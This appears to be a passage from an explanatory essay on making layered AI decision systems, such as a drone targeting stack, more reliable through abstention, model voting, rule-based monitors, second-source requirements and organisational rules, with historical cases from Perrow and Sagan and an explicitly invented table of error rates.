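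Real scores rarely separate easy cases from hard ones this neatly. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small model Qwen-7B answered questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The best confidence score in the comparison gave a risk of 37.5% at 80% coverage and 25.7% at 50%. For every 100 questions, that is 30 wrong answers at 80% coverage and about 13 at 50%. Declining the extra 30 questions therefore avoided about 17 errors but also lost about 13 right answers. Asking the model to check its own answers worked less well, with a risk of 39.5% at 80% coverage.

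Requiring a very low error rate can leave most cases undecided. *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (2026) cites earlier work on questions about images, in which limiting errors to 1% of answers meant answering less than 7.5% of the questions when the model's own scores determined when to abstain, and about 15.6% when a separately trained selector did. Newer models should do better, but a commander who asks for a 1% error rate needs to know what share of cases the system will still decide.

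All this depends on the confidence scores. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that risk falls steadily as coverage falls, if higher confidence means a lower chance of error. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a threshold that keeps a neural network's risk below a set level with high probability, as *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts. The guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs such as the drainage pipes, which the classifier may label a rocket launcher with high confidence.

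A layer can also give a partial answer. The National Academies describe prediction sets, which are lists of labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. For the vehicle under the net, the list might be "truck or rocket launcher". This gives the ranking model more information than "unknown" would, but a list of ten labels would help little.

The strongest argument for abstention is that later layers can repair a missing answer more easily than a false one. Santos also made workers time out and made a shared tool fail briefly, and accuracy did not fall measurably in any layout. The system detected that something was missing and tried again. A false record in the right format often did not trigger a retry.

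*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) studies such repairs mathematically, using methods for restoring lost bits in a transmission. Each agent judges one claim or declines, and checks on groups of claims help resolve the missing judgments. If a check confirms four steps of a proof together, it settles all four, but if it fails, it identifies the wrong step only when the other three are already known to be correct. Some groups of claims stay unresolved however many rounds the agents run. For example, the tracker may need the classifier to determine whether two boxes show one vehicle, while the classifier needs the tracker to separate them first. The theory assumes that every answer an agent gives is correct, so it doesn't cover confident mistakes.

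### Voting

When a layer has to answer, several models can vote. Patel and colleagues calculate the error rate for five models that each err 5% of the time. A majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong, and with independent errors this happens with probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%.

If five voters are each wrong 5% of the time and share a tenth of their errors, the majority is wrong about 0.6% of the time. Adding more voters could not bring that below 0.5%, because in that share of cases all of them are wrong together.

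The most striking success of voting comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They called the model separately for each move, gave it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position.

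For each move, the system kept requesting answers until one led every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues report for short answers, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero with k = 1, because the first answer always wins. The chance rises to 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. The researchers used k = 3, which required at least three million calls, and their system made no errors. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which was neither large nor new.

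The task suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The moves were all of one kind, and a program could check whether two answers matched. Passing on the position of the disks gave the next call everything it needed, and the prompts did not grow as the puzzle went on. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never failed on the same move.

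Even so, the first two answers were both wrong on more moves of the full puzzle than chance would explain, so some errors were shared. The system reduced the problem by discarding very long or badly formatted answers, which were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle and that they tested execution rather than insight. Nobody can divide "Is that a rocket launcher?" into a million small steps with known rules. If five copies of the classifier see the pipes and none has a label for them, they may all vote for "launcher". Splitting a task helps when each handover is complete and each step is easy to check, as in the puzzle. In the tax cases, later workers could not easily tell a false record from a true one.

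### Simple monitors

A monitor is a separate component that blocks any of the stack's output that breaks a rule. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends such guardrails, which bring the system to a safe state when a model fails, like a safety valve on a gas tank. Because the monitor doesn't have to produce the right answer, it can be a short program with no learned parts, which engineers can check line by line.

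For the drone, a monitor could block a strike if the target is near a listed school or friendly unit, or if it appears in only one image. The stack would then keep observing. Requiring a second image might have saved the pipes, but only if that image came from another angle and the detector recognised them from there.

Waymo's cars have a validation layer that compares every planned path with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks dangerous paths. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so part of it is learned and may make the same mistakes as the driving model. The company has not said in these accounts how often the layer intervenes or how often those interventions are correct.

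A monitor can check only what it can measure. If it gets its list of objects from the same detector as the rest of the system, it will miss whatever the detector missed. The National Academies caution that extra safeguards may not fully make up for a model's failure to recognise things. For example, if a detector mistakes a pile of pipes for a launcher, a rule against striking near schools won't catch the error when the pipes are far from any school.

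Some situations also have no safe state. A car can usually stop and the convoy can wait, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them. If they had been right, holding fire could have killed them.

### Rules for the organisation

Armed forces can also limit what people may do with a stack's output, for example by labelling intelligence that AI helped to produce. The report on the Chinese ship looked like ordinary intelligence work, and a label might have led someone to check it sooner. But if AI contributes to nearly every report, the label no longer distinguishes doubtful reports from sound ones. A more useful label would show whether a person had compared the claims with their sources. The same applies to nuclear assessments, where leaders may not know AI was involved.

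A stricter rule would require a second, separate source before anyone uses force, much as missile warning requires two kinds of sensor. The rule has to define "separate" so that a second report from the same database or model doesn't count, and source links make this easier to check. In the ship case, the rule would have required the check that officials happened to make when aircraft were already in the air. The drawback is that some real targets have only one source, and a mobile launcher may leave before a second one is available.

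Commanders can gain time for such checks by choosing steps they can reverse. Sending the convoy on a detour wastes an hour if the launcher is really a pile of pipes, while a strike can't be undone. A rule could require a delay before any strike unless friendly forces are under attack. The delay helps little if nobody uses it to check the evidence, and an enemy may use it to escape or fire first.

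### Can safeguards make a system less safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable when a system's parts interact in complex ways and there is little time to recover. Safety devices add more parts and interactions. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

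The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

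Sagan later described how redundancy can fail through people's behaviour as well as through shared faults. People may leave a check to someone else, or take more risks because they feel protected. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a commander who opens the images for half of all recommendations corrects 36% of the wrong ones, so 64 out of 100 get through. The unit then adds a monitor that blocks 30% of wrong recommendations. The commander trusts it and now opens the images for only one recommendation in ten, which lowers the commander's correction rate to 7.2%. The number that get through is

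100 × 0.70 × 0.928 = 65.

The monitor works as intended, but the unit is no safer than before.

From the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied high-reliability organisations, which have few serious accidents despite complex and dangerous work. The group looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. These organisations used a lot of redundancy, trained constantly, encouraged people to report their own mistakes and let whoever was closest to a problem act on it. They still made errors, but the "errors don't disable" such an organisation, according to a summary quoted by Patel and colleagues.

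This research shows that layers of safeguards can work, but not how often they do, because the group chose organisations that already had good records. Those organisations also got frequent feedback: a carrier crew launches and lands aircraft many times a day and soon learns whether a procedure works. A drone unit could learn in a similar way if someone regularly went to see what had been standing beside the road. Nuclear warning staff have never had a real attack to learn from, so Perrow's and Sagan's objection is stronger in their case. Patel and colleagues cite the research to support voting among models, but much of it describes people noticing unfamiliar problems, which a vote among similar models doesn't provide.

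### The drone's stack with all the remedies

The table shows the remedies applied in turn to 10,000 scenes. All the rates are invented. Each layer's error rate applies only to scenes that earlier layers got right, and no layer corrects an error except where the table shows a correction.

| Remedy added | Assumed effect | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each of the five layers errs on 1% | 490 | 0 |
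| Fewer layers | One model replaces the first three layers and errs on 2% | 395 | 0 |
| Abstention | That model declines 5% of scenes, including half of its errors | 287 | 500 |
| Source check | A program corrects 80% of the language model's errors | 213 | 500 |
| Voting | Five ranking models each err on 1% and share a tenth of their errors | 128 | 500 |
| Monitor | It blocks 30% of wrong recommendations and 1% of right ones | 90 | 632 |
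| Separate source | It fails to confirm 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones | 18 | 1,632 |

The stack now gives 8,368 recommendations, of which 18, or 0.2%, are wrong, compared with 4.9% at the start. But it leaves about one scene in six undecided, and an analyst who spent 15 minutes on each of these would need 408 hours. The table also assumes that the source check never rejects a sound sentence, that the ranking has a right answer to vote for, and that the new safeguards don't make anyone less careful.

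Before the monitor acts, 100 of the 128 remaining errors come from the first model. Abstention removed the errors that model made with low confidence but not those it made with high confidence, and neither the source check nor the vote compares its output with the world. The separate source is the first remedy in the table that can do so reliably, so the most important assumption is that this source is independent. If it repeated half of the 90 errors that reach it, perhaps because it used the same track database, 54 wrong recommendations would remain instead of 18.
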